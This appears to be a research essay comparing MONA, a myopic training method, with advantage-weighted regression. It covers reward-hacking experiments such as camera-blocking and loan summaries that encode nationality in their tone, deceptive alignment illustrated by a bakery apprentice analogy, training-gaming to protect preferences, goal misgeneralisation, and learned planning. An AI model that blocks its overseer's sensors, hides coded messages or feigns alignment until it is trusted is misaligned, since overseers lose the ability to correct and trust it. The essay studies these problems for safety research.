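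Another task, a series of auctions between two agents, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding but always returned to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

### Looking further ahead in the gridworld

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, has longer episodes. An agent on a four-by-four grid can push two boxes into a hole, and it receives a reward of 1 per box and −0.01 per step. Its designers want it to push in one box. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can push in both boxes if it first blocks the camera with one of them.

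To simulate an overseer, the researchers calculated the best policy for a corrected reward that penalises a second box. The approval for each action was the value of the resulting state if this policy chose every action from then on.

Suppose the direct route takes 6 steps, blocking the camera and clearing it again would add 4, and the complete hack takes 15. The direct route earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and the hack earns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so an agent that maximises its return blocks the camera. If the well-behaved policy took over after the blocking move, it would not use the blocked camera to push in a second box, so it would earn at most 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. Approval therefore favours the direct route, even though nobody told the overseer to watch for tampering.

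In the experiment, the agent optimised reward over horizons ranging from 1 step to the full 50. Unlike a discount factor, this horizon counts rewards within the limit in full and ignores later ones. With an accurate overseer, the agent with a one-step horizon behaved as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera from more starting positions.

They then added random noise to the approval. With a noisy overseer, a one-step agent often failed the task, so the agent needed a longer horizon to compensate. The horizon at which it began to hack hardly changed, so the range of safe and useful horizons narrowed from the lower end. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon still worked well, which surprised Lindner. But he told Filan that random noise is a mild sort of error, and that a systematic bias towards moves that prepare a hack could be worse. Removing the approval altogether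 led to less hacking than very noisy approval did, but the agent then needed a longer horizon to solve the task.

Another version used PPO to train a neural network that already blocked the camera every time. MONA removed this behavior in about as many steps as it needed to teach the task from scratch. The change in incentives must have caused this. A short horizon also makes an agent less likely to discover a hack, but that cannot explain the result, because this agent began with the hack.

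### When approval comes from outcomes

Good forecasts take a lot of work, so an alternative is to have a program run the episode and see what happens. After the agent acts, a frozen policy, meaning one that training no longer changes, finishes the episode, and the return it gets is used as the approval for the agent's action. This method is related to decoupled approval, an earlier proposal for stopping agents from tampering with their own feedback. It also appears to preserve the point of myopic optimisation, since the agent never gets credit for anything it does later and has no reason to cooperate with its future self.

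Farquhar and colleagues used this kind of approval in the loan experiment that illustrated semi-myopic training. The agent optimised only the score for its summary, but it still conveyed the applicant's nationality through its tone. A frozen model read the summary and made the decision. When the researchers changed the applicant's nationality, the decisions changed, much as they had under ordinary training.

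The frozen model was more likely to reject an applicant after reading a gloomy summary, as a human reader might be, though nobody had trained it to decode anything. The correct decision in these data is to reject English applicants, so gloomy summaries of them led to more correct decisions and therefore more approval. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval has to depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences.

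They describe the result as a return of multi-step reward hacking, but one of their appendices suggests a more careful description. There they gave the ordinary agent's summaries to a frozen model and compared its decisions with the agent's own. Early in training, the frozen model did almost as well, so the agent was mainly exploiting the way any copy of the model would react to tone. They call this closer to a single-step hack. Later, the summaries worked much better when the agent itself read them, which suggests it had developed something like a private code. Approval from a frozen later policy brought back the first strategy but gave the agent no reason to develop the second, because a frozen reader never learns the code.

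The frozen reader is one case on a spectrum. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to calculate approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The last column of the table below adds the advantage-weighted signal that most resembles each one. These matches are inferences, because the paper did not test advantage-weighted regression.

| How the overseer gets the score | How it can go wrong | Similar signal for an actor |
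|---|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer to finish the task | Rejects good plans that the overseer could not carry out | None |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | A single action can look better than it is | None |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning the hack behind it | None |
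| Finishes the episode personally and uses the reward | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack | A critic of the recorded policy |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator gets approval | AWAC's critic of the current actor |
| Lets the agent finish in the real environment and repeats the calculations of ordinary training | Identical to ordinary training | AWR with full returns |

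The experiments in which MONA prevented hacking in the two language tasks used the second method. The frozen reader belongs with the fourth.

### Why a fitted critic resembles the frozen reader

The resemblance arises because, in Q^μ(s, a), the recorded policy μ makes every later choice. If μ takes the place of the frozen model, Q^μ is the average of the scores in the loan experiment. A critic usually estimates that average from past episodes instead of playing out a new one each time, but it still estimates what happened, not what someone thought of the plan.

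Suppose an AWR actor writes the loan summaries. In the record, 90% of summaries are neutral, and the reader decides correctly 70% of the time after reading them, for an average reward of 0.4. The other 10% happen to have a tone that matches the applicant's nationality, and the reader decides correctly 80% of the time after reading those, for an average reward of 0.6. The value of an application is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42, so slanted summaries have an advantage of 0.18 and neutral ones have an advantage of −0.02.

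At AWR's usual temperature of 0.05, with weights capped at 20, a critic that has learned these averages gives slanted summaries a weight of 20 and neutral ones a weight of 0.67. A single fit raises the share of slanted summaries from 10% to about 77%.

The result would be different if the overseer's forecasts replaced the critic. An overseer who doesn't notice the tone expects the same quality of decision from both kinds of summary. Both kinds then have an advantage of 0 and a weight of 1, so the actor keeps the proportions in the record. An overseer who does notice would presumably score the slanted summaries lower. AWR's actor loss allows such scores, since a designer could set the discount factor to zero and use r^I + r^A as the reward without changing the regression. A method that follows MONA's rule and one that breaks it can therefore use the same loss.

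In their interview, Filan and Lindner worked out that the overseer most at risk is one who correctly predicts that an action will lead to a high reward but does not see what is objectionable about how the action earns it. An overseer who does not foresee the reward gives the action no special approval, and one who foresees both the reward and the objectionable way of earning it disapproves. Lindner thought people would rarely be in the risky position. But a critic trained to predict returns is in it almost by design, because it learns how much reward follows an action and has no separate way to represent whether anyone would object to how the agent got it.

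In the gridworld, however, the approval was also the value function of a fixed policy, and it prevented the hack, so we shouldn't reject every estimate based on a frozen policy. The two cases differ because the gridworld's fixed policy would never push in a second box after someone blocked the camera, whereas the frozen loan reader did respond to tone. Whether such a score prevents a hack therefore depends on whether the policy that makes the later choices would complete it.

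For an advantage-weighted actor, this depends on the recorded data. Using the earlier numbers for Camera Dropbox without discounting, suppose that a share p of the recorded episodes with a blocked camera go on to complete the hack for 1.85, while the rest clear the camera and earn 0.90. A critic that evaluates the recorded policy gives blocking a value of 0.90 + 0.95p, which exceeds the 0.94 for the direct route once p is above about 4%. If the agent makes a single choice between the two continuations, IQL's critic with τ = 0.9 values blocking above the direct route once p is above about 0.5%, because it gives extra weight to the higher return. A more capable critic can therefore pass credit to the preparation for a hack from far fewer examples.

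The analogy also has limits in the other direction. The loan agent could keep inventing new phrasings and see how the reader reacted to each. An actor trained on a fixed record gets reliable scores only for the kinds of action in the record, so it is less likely to discover an unfamiliar hack. AWR loses this protection when it collects fresh data with each new actor.

### Learning the approval from examples

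Scoring every action by hand would be impractical in a large task, so MONA would probably need a learned model of approval. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested learned approval with a repackaged version of the public gridworld code. Heath first confirmed the original contrast from the MONA team's released data, without repeating the training. In those data, ordinary PPO ended with 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA with exact approval ended with no hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour.

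Heath then trained two classifiers on sampled episodes. One predicted the probability that an action would be part of intended behaviour, and the other predicted the probability that it would be part of a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run with this learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. No other setting with learned approval produced strong reward hacking either.

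The lack of hacking is weak evidence for safety. The best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that usually fails the task has also had little chance to learn a complicated way of cheating. Heath attributes the low success rate to too little training and presents the runs as a pilot.

Heath's classifiers learned from episodes, much as AWR's critic does, but they learned to separate intended behaviour from hacks, whereas the critic learns only the total reward. Outcomes can therefore provide useful approval if someone can label the hacks among them. MONA expects future agents to find hacks that people cannot recognise, so its method was meant to work without that ability. A classifier like Heath's would have no labelled examples of such hacks to learn from.

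### The limits of MONA

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, an agent could write code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer, without any preparation in the previous step. Sycophancy, where a chatbot tells people what they want to hear, is also a single-step hack. Lindner told Filan that training chatbots on human ratings of single responses is already close to MONA, so MONA would offer no new protection there.

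A designer can shorten the steps so that less can go wrong within each one. For example, an overseer might check an agent's approach after an hour instead of judging the finished work after a day. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the agent could not do irreparable harm. But that length is hard to determine for a very capable agent, and shorter steps require more frequent approval.

MONA can also limit performance. AlphaGo's Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 at first looked like a mistake to expert commentators. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, since the overseer would have to see its value in advance. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure. He recalled that Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they had seen it, and a panel of experts might have approved of it. He suggested training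 a Go program using a good amateur's value estimates as the approval signal, to measure how far it could surpass its overseer. Lindner liked the idea. He expects such agents to exceed their overseers because recognising a good plan is easier than inventing one, but nobody has measured by how much in a realistic task.

Shorter horizons are not safer in every task either. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. Looking further ahead led to a worse result here, but in another task the short-sighted agent could stumble into a hack because its first move happens to be rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues think such accidents are much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks.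 Lindner said they had looked for assumptions that would let them prove a strong guarantee but had found none that satisfied them.

MONA also limits only what training rewards, so it doesn't guarantee how the trained agent will behave. A model may bring habits or aims from earlier training, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that it could pursue hacks MONA never encouraged. In the gridworld, MONA removed an existing hack because the approval made the intended route score higher. If an overseer gives a hack and its honest alternative the same score, training doesn't push the agent away from the hack. An AWR actor trained on the loan overseer's forecasts would go on slanting 10% of its summaries, the same share as in the record.

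## The view that the actor's own reasoning is what matters

Hubinger accepted Ngo's equivalence but did not think it determines what kind of agent the training produces. Two networks could go through the same training and behave identically throughout, even if one predicts what a far-sighted agent would do at each step and the other pursues that agent's goal.

### Imitating a planner or being one

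Hubinger's example, which he called silly, is a Q-learning agent with an odd habit. A network that imitates this agent will pick up the habit, but a network that optimises for reward has no reason to.

The difference becomes more serious in a new situation. Suppose two apprentices, Anna and Ben, have both learned to do exactly what the head baker does. Anna tries at every moment to do what the head baker would do, while Ben wants the bakery to sell as much good bread as possible over the coming years. One day flour runs short, and a supplier would sell the bakery more if an apprentice lied about a rival's offer. Anna doesn't lie, because the head baker would never lie to a supplier, but Ben does if he expects to get away with it.

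Ben also has a reason to hide his willingness to lie until the head baker leaves him in charge of the shop. This is the deceptive alignment that worries Hubinger. Anna has no reason to do this, because her aim at each step concerns only that step.

Anna may still think about the future. To copy the head baker before a holiday rush, she may have to work out how the head baker would plan for it. She counts as myopic under Hubinger's working definition, which is roughly that an agent's goal concerns only its own action and not what the action leads to. Such an agent can reason about distant consequences, provided it does so only to predict someone else's choice.

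Imitation is also only as safe as the behaviour it copies. Demski pointed out that an agent trained one step at a time to imitate another agent that seeks long-term approval might copy that agent's preparations for fooling the supervisor. AWR's actor copies recorded behaviour reweighted by return, and nobody has vetted that mixture as one might vet an expert chosen to demonstrate the task.

Even a truly myopic agent could behave deceptively. In Hubinger and his co-author's button example, pressing gives +1 now. They vary the example so that the penalty of −10 falls on every agent after step 1,000. An agent that does not know which step it is in will not press if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000. An agent unsure whether its training is over might behave well for a similar reason.

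In the original version, where the next agent receives the −10, an agent might also assume that its predecessor reasoned as it does. If it presses, the predecessor presumably pressed too, so it gets 1 − 10 = −9. If neither presses, it gets 0. The essay therefore proposes looking for a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, under which agents ignore such considerations.

### What would select for the imitator

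One participant in the discussion asked Hubinger why myopic training would select a network that tries to match an overseer rather than one that has adopted the overseer's goal. Both do equally well in training if they take the same actions.

Hubinger replied by distinguishing imitation from approval. Under imitation, the overseer produces an answer independently, and the loss measures how far the network's answer is from it. Nobody judges the network's answer by its effects, so a manipulative answer doesn't reduce the loss unless the overseer would have given it too. Under approval, someone scores the network's answer after seeing it, so a manipulative answer might get a high score.

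His critics agreed that myopic cognition would be valuable, but replied that his account still described the training, not what happens inside the network. Hubinger cared much less about whether the training was myopic, and thought a non-myopic procedure might well produce a myopic agent.

AWR's regression is closer to imitation than to approval. It measures how far the actor's probabilities are from a target, and on a fixed record nobody scores the actor's own choices. The target also preserves some quirks of the recorded behaviour. Suppose the recorded baker taps the starter jar on 90% of evenings, and tapping makes no difference to the bread. Tapping and not tapping then have the same advantage, so the fitted actor also taps on 90% of evenings.

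If tapping lowers the return by 0.05, fitting the actor at AWR's usual temperature of 0.05 multiplies its odds of tapping by e^(−1), and it still taps on about 77% of evenings. The regression would penalise an agent that only maximised return, because that agent would never tap.

So AWR favours an imitator over a pure maximiser, but only slightly. After five rounds on fresh data, tapping would fall to about 6%. A network could also satisfy the regression by pursuing the long-term goal in general and tapping jars as an exception.

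Hubinger has also argued that training could make a myopic agent non-myopic. Suppose training rewards an agent for baking both rye and wheat bread, but the agent cares only about today's rye. It neglects the wheat loaves and scores badly. If it also cared about rye bread in future years, it might bake good wheat loaves during training to keep its preference from being corrected, then bake only rye afterwards. Lengthening its horizon would therefore raise its reward, and might take a smaller change to the network than replacing its preference. This remains a theoretical possibility, and it requires an agent that already understands its own training.

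### Habits, scores and look-ahead

Anna and Ben both reason about what they are doing, but an advantage-weighted actor might be much simpler. It could store habits that link each familiar situation to an action. It could learn to predict which actions the critic would score highly, and so contain a rough approximation of the critic's scoring. Or it could look ahead, choosing its next action by representing possible future actions and their results.

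Suppose a robot delivers a parcel down one of two corridors. The short corridor takes four moves and the long one eight, delivery earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Entering the short corridor is worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, and entering the long one 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. If the training data contain both choices equally often, a single regression fit with a temperature of 0.05 makes the actor choose the short corridor over 99% of the time.

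Any of the three mechanisms could produce this behaviour. They lead to different predictions once the building changes:

| What changes | Stored habits | Predicted critic scores | Look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crate visibly blocks the far end of the short corridor | Enters the short corridor | Enters it too, unless the critic learned from blocked corridors | Takes the long corridor, if the network has learned that crates block the way |
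| A new door offers a quicker route | Walks past it | Uses it if the view beyond resembles high-scoring situations | Uses it after working out where it leads |
| The clerk always sat by a plant, so the critic learned to value the plant, and someone moves it | Goes to the usual desk | Goes to the plant | Plans a route to whichever one the network has learned to pursue |

If the crate were hidden round a bend, all three would enter the short corridor, so the test only works when the robot can see what has changed. The plant also shows that a robot can plan ahead well and still go somewhere other than the intended goal.

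For safety, the main concern is that the actor will carry out an undesired strategy that isn't in the recorded data. An actor that relies on stored habits is unlikely to do this. An actor that looks ahead could do it by combining steps that never occurred together in the data. The risk is intermediate for an actor that follows predicted scores, because it can reach unfamiliar situations, but only if each step resembles something the critic valued.

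The experiments relevant to this question tested networks trained with losses other than weighted regression that have a separate term for each decision or word. They can show what such training can produce, but not what an AWR actor actually learns.

### A chess network that learned from search

The closest case is Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network takes a single position and gives a probability for each legal move. It was trained to match how often searches run by an earlier version of the engine visited each move.

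This loss closely resembles AWR's. Both train the network to match a target distribution over actions in a single state, and both targets already reflect what happens later. But Leela gets the search's full distribution for every position, while AWR's actor gets one recorded action and a weight.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles that each have a single winning move, and kept the roughly 22,500 that the Leela network solved but a weaker version of it did not. In a typical puzzle, the player sacrifices a piece, the opponent captures it, and the player then makes a decisive third move. If Leela looks ahead, it should represent the third move when it chooses the first.

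To test this, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, and ran the network on the altered position. They then copied its internal activity for one square into a run on the original position. If this changed the output, the network was using information held at that square.

At layer 10 of the 15-layer network, copying the activity for the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying the activity for the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

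They also found a single connection that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Cutting it lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting all 4,095 other connections in the same part of the network. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the third move's destination from the network's activity. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

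The experiment deliberately used difficult positions, so it does not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play. It also followed only one line of moves per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reported evidence that the network considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, although this depends heavily on the position.

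Training on one decision at a time can therefore produce look-ahead. But the experiments do not show whether the network represents the third move because it pursues checkmate or because this helps it predict what the search would have chosen, so they do not settle whether Anna or Ben is right.

Look-ahead may also fail to determine what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would have chosen if its computation had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the move from an intermediate layer was correct but the final move was wrong.

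Look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles. A probe could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved. But the later layers increasingly favored cautious moves, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced the solution with a quiet move that neither captured a piece nor gave check. Adjusting the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats let it solve 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

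They also ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, and on average it put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. The network's loss would therefore have favoured the solution if these positions had come up in training, but they probably never did. A preference that made sense in ordinary games had carried over to positions where it was wrong.

A single actor could use both habit and look-ahead, with habit deciding some moves and look-ahead deciding others. If researchers found look-ahead in an AWR actor, they would still need to test which of the two decides its actions in unfamiliar situations. An actor that appears to act only from habit might also be able to plan, and a change in its inputs could lead it to do so.

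### Plans in a box-pushing game

Leela's training targets came from a search that plans explicitly, but an agent can also learn to plan without such examples. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

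The agent was model-free, meaning that its designers gave it no explicit model for predicting the results of its moves. It learned from reward over 250 million steps, and its training signal was closer to the policy gradients described earlier than to AWR's regression.

Bush and colleagues would call the agent a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. The predicted directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board.

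The researchers then changed the routes. They built levels with a short way and a long way to solve the puzzle, and altered the agent's internal activity so that it represented the long way. The intervention counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the worse route:

| Layer altered | Agent's own route | Same, random change | Box's route | Same, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
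| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Changing the represented routes changes where the agent goes, so they are more than a by-product of choosing moves. The routes also became more accurate when the researchers forced the agent to stand still for five steps before acting, as one would expect from a search that improves with time.

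The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples in which it drops a blocked route for a longer one, and others in which it adapts as walls appear and disappear. An agent that looks ahead should respond this way to the crate in the corridor, but selected examples don't establish how reliably this agent does so. The network was also well suited to the game, because its internal grid matched the board and it ran several rounds of computation before each move. The researchers found signs of planning in a more standard network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

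*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at how a similar Sokoban network builds its plans. It identifies 59 channels (layers of the network's internal grid) that store future moves. Erasing the information these channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing the same to a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

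The network starts a route at each box and each target and extends it one square at a time. When a route hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last few steps, which lets another route replace it. The weights that extend the routes encode how each move changes a position, so the network has learned part of a model of the game without being given one.

Strengthening these weights by a factor of 1.4 let the agent, trained only on 10 × 10 boards, solve a level on a 40 × 40 board. Memorised responses to familiar boards would not explain that. The researchers call their account partial. They analysed one network in detail, then checked the main findings on four others.

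The Sokoban results make look-ahead in an AWR actor more plausible than the Leela results do, because the Sokoban agent learned to look ahead from rewards, without copying a search. But agents that don't plan do very badly at Sokoban. In the two-corridor delivery task, habits would be enough, and nothing in the regression would favour a more elaborate solution.

### Preparing for later words

The Sokoban networks also differ from a simple AWR actor by carrying internal activity from one step to the next, so the loss on a later move can adjust the computation at an earlier one. Language models are similar. Each position in a text has its own loss for predicting the next token (roughly, the next word), but the network can reuse its internal results from earlier positions. Training therefore adjusts the earlier computation partly to improve later predictions.

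*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) measured how much this matters. In pre-caching, a model computes something useless for the current prediction because it will help later. Under the "breadcrumbs" explanation, the model computes only what helps now, and this happens to be useful later. The paper compared ordinary training with "myopic" training, which prevents later losses from adjusting earlier computations. This sense of "myopic" is unrelated to a discount factor.

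The first experiment used a task that rewards preparation. The model reads a series of random numbers, and at each position the answer is either the current number or a sum of ten sine values computed from earlier numbers. A model that computes each sine value as the number arrives only has to add them up later. When the sum was required 30% of the time, ordinary training reached a normalised error of 0.003, while myopic training reached 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Probes also found the sine values in the ordinarily trained model before they were needed for a sum.

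On real text, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 did only slightly worse with myopic training, with a loss of 3.40 compared with 3.28 after ordinary training. A version that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model still got most of the benefit of context from breadcrumbs. A model trained to focus entirely on the current token while reading the ordinary model's earlier results had a loss of 3.26, so preparing for later tokens had raised the ordinary model's loss by only about 0.02. In a separate test on models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching was more important in larger models.

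How much information a model holds about later tokens also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared this information across tasks, before the model produced the next token. On text from an artificial grammar, the information faded steadily after the next few tokens. On a path-finding task, the model held a comparatively large amount of information about tokens much further ahead, even when it had been trained only to predict the next one. The measurement is correlational, so it does not show that the model used the information to choose the next token.

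Pre-caching is also a weaker kind of foresight than Ben's. The training text is fixed, so a model's prediction at one position cannot change which words come next. The model may sacrifice a little accuracy now to be more accurate later, but it isn't trained to choose words that will make later ones easier to predict.

For AWR, the actor's structure therefore matters as well as its loss. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the actor reads each state separately, so the gradient from a later decision's loss cannot pass back through the computation behind an earlier decision. In a network that reads whole episodes, it can, even though every term of the loss still concerns one decision. Leela learned to look ahead without any such gradient path between moves, so an actor that lacks one could still plan within a single decision.

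### Actors and critics with different goals

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found a case where an actor and its critic disagreed about unfamiliar situations, which should not happen if the actor had simply learned to predict the critic's preferences. The researchers used PPO to train an agent on CoinRun, a video game where it has to avoid obstacles and reach a coin. The only reward came from the coin, which was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level.

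When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills but appears to pursue the wrong goal. Further tests, which separated the actor from the critic, showed that neither had learned to pursue or value the coin specifically. The actor had learned to move right and would continue past the wall, while the critic assigned high value to reaching the wall.

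During training, moving right, reaching the wall and collecting the coin all coincided. The critic could predict returns well from the wall, and the resulting advantages reinforced moving right, so the actor and the critic did not have to rely on the same feature. The same could happen in AWR, where the critic influences the actor only through the weight on each recorded action. Even if the critic valued the right thing, a designer could not infer that the actor pursued it.

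The CoinRun actor does not fit the simplest form of critic prediction, but the test gives little evidence about whether it had habits or look-ahead. Langosco and colleagues define goals by behaviour. Roughly, an agent has a goal if the pursuit of some reward explains its actions better than an arbitrary policy does. An agent that always moves right could meet this definition without planning.

Leela is a second example of disagreement. Besides move probabilities, the network outputs an estimate of who will win, which acts as a kind of critic. In 97.0% of the puzzles where the network dropped the right answer, Sandmann and colleagues found that this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network preferred. However, the comparison favors the estimate, because the network computes it from the position after the move but has to compute the move probabilities from the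 position before it.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. When they reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed the reward. An agent that looked ahead to the reward would have skipped the extra keys, but this one behaved as though keys were valuable in themselves, which an actor might learn from advantages that had always favoured picking them up.

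These experiments also suggest a practical answer to the question put to Hubinger. What an actor learns depends partly on which explanations fit its training data, and more varied data rule some of them out. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original CoinRun failure and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. A designer who trains an actor on a fixed dataset cannot add such variety afterwards, so the regression cannot distinguish between features that always occur together in the data.

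## How much of the critic's foresight the actor takes up

The CoinRun agent's actor and critic had learned to favour different things. Even when the two agree, the actor may take up only part of what the critic has learned, because the critic influences the actor only through the advantage weights. If the critic's foresight makes such an actor dangerous, it matters how much of that foresight the actor takes up.

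### What reweighting can change

In any state, one fit multiplies the odds between two recorded actions by the ratio of their weights. An action that never occurs in the record has no term in the loss, so no weight can raise its probability, however highly the critic would score it. (A neural network will still give it a little probability, by generalising from similar states.)

Temperature and clipping limit the ratio. Larchenko's clothes-folding system clips advantages to ±2, so the ratio cannot exceed e⁴, or about 55. An action that makes up 1% of the record can therefore rise to at most 36% in one fit, and one that makes up 0.01% can rise to at most 0.5%.

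Peng and colleagues capped the weights at 20 but set no floor, so the cap limits the weighting less than it seems to. At their temperature of 0.05, an action with an advantage of −0.5 has a weight of about 0.00005, so its odds relative to an action at the cap fall by a factor of more than 400,000.

The restriction takes another form when actions are continuous. Suppose the baker's diary records oven temperatures of 200, 210 and 220 degrees equally often, and the critic estimates that each extra 10 degrees adds 1 to the value of the loaf. An actor that outputs a single number and learns by squared error will output the weighted average of the recorded temperatures, which is about 216 degrees at β = 1. Lowering β moves the output towards 220 but never past it. If the best loaf needs 230 degrees, the regression can't reach that temperature, even though the critic's estimates already increase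 in that direction.

### One critic, three ways to use it

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, measured how much this restriction reduces performance. They trained critics on fixed datasets without an actor, then used each critic in three ways.

One was AWR. Another, called DDPG+BC, trains the actor to maximise

Q(s, m(s)) + α log π(a|s)

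where m(s) is the actor's average action in state s, a is the recorded action, and α sets the strength of the second term, which rewards plain imitation. This method differentiates through the critic to find out which change in the action would raise its score. With a moderate imitation term, it could set the oven to 230 degrees, which the baker never tried. With too weak a term it could set 300, because the critic's estimate goes on rising there, although no loaf ever tested it.

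The remaining method, SfBC, uses the critic only when the agent acts. It trains a policy purely by imitation, samples several actions from it, and takes the one the critic scores highest.

Park and colleagues varied the amount of data for the critic and the actor separately, producing a grid of scores for each combination of task, critic and method. If scores rise mainly with the data for one of the two, that component is limiting the agent's performance. The grids summarise 15,488 training runs on eight simulated tasks, with eight random seeds per cell and separate tuning for each cell. The three critics were IQL's critic, a one-step critic of the recorded behaviour and, for tasks where the goal changes, a contrastive critic, which learns to tell states that followed an action from states picked at random.

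DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and critic. These are some of the scores, averaged over each grid:

| Task and critic | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, exploratory data, IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Half-cheetah, exploratory data, one-step | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Large maze, changing goals, contrastive | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Large maze, one goal, IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
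| Kitchen, IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Hopper, IQL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Robot arm working from images, IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

The robot arm is the exception, and Park and colleagues count the hopper as a tie. The difference is small in several other settings. AWR did worst on the exploratory data, where it scored between 49% and 70% of what DDPG+BC did. These data came from programs that explored without regard to the reward, so they contain few good actions, and AWR can only copy actions in the data.

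In AWR's grids, scores also always depended on the actor's data, either mainly or together with the critic's. In the maze with changing goals, this held at every temperature tested. With a weak imitation term, DDPG+BC's scores depended mainly on the critic's data, as one would expect of an actor that follows its critic closely. Lowering AWR's temperature did not make up the difference, since AWR still did poorly on the walking robot at a temperature of 0.01.

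Park and colleagues conclude that how the critic is used often matters more than how it is trained. Their one exception is the large single-goal maze, where rewards are sparse and routes are long. All three methods scored 0 there with a one-step critic, so on the task that most needed long-horizon credit assignment, whether the actor learned anything still depended on the critic.

### Why some of the critic goes unused

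Part of the explanation is that AWR trains its actor to imitate actions in the dataset, so the actor stays within their range even when the critic favours actions outside it. On the walking robot, AWR's actions clustered around the middle of the range, while those of DDPG+BC spread out towards the extremes.

The sharp weights produced by a low temperature can also leave the actor learning from only a few examples, because a recorded action with a weight of e¹⁰ counts as much as about 3,000 actions with a weight of e². On the smallest maze dataset, AWR at a temperature of one third overfitted severely.

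The last reason that Park and colleagues give implies that the critic's influence can disappear altogether. AWR's weights are all positive, so a recorded action becomes less likely only when other actions in the same state are reinforced more. If the diary also recorded the exact temperature of the kitchen, no two evenings would be quite alike. A large enough network could then treat each evening as a separate state with one recorded action and make that action nearly certain whatever its weight, which would be plain imitation. Real networks generalise between similar evenings, so this is a limiting case, but it shows that a more powerful actor does not necessarily take up more of the critic's foresight.

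A different experiment suggests that much of the remaining loss does not come from the weights. Park and colleagues let IQL agents continue training on fresh experience in six tasks and compared their actions with an expert's. In many of the tasks, the agents improved and their errors fell in states they reached through their own actions, while their errors in states from the original dataset stayed flat. A fixed dataset contains little information about the states an agent reaches on its own, so the actor has to extrapolate there.

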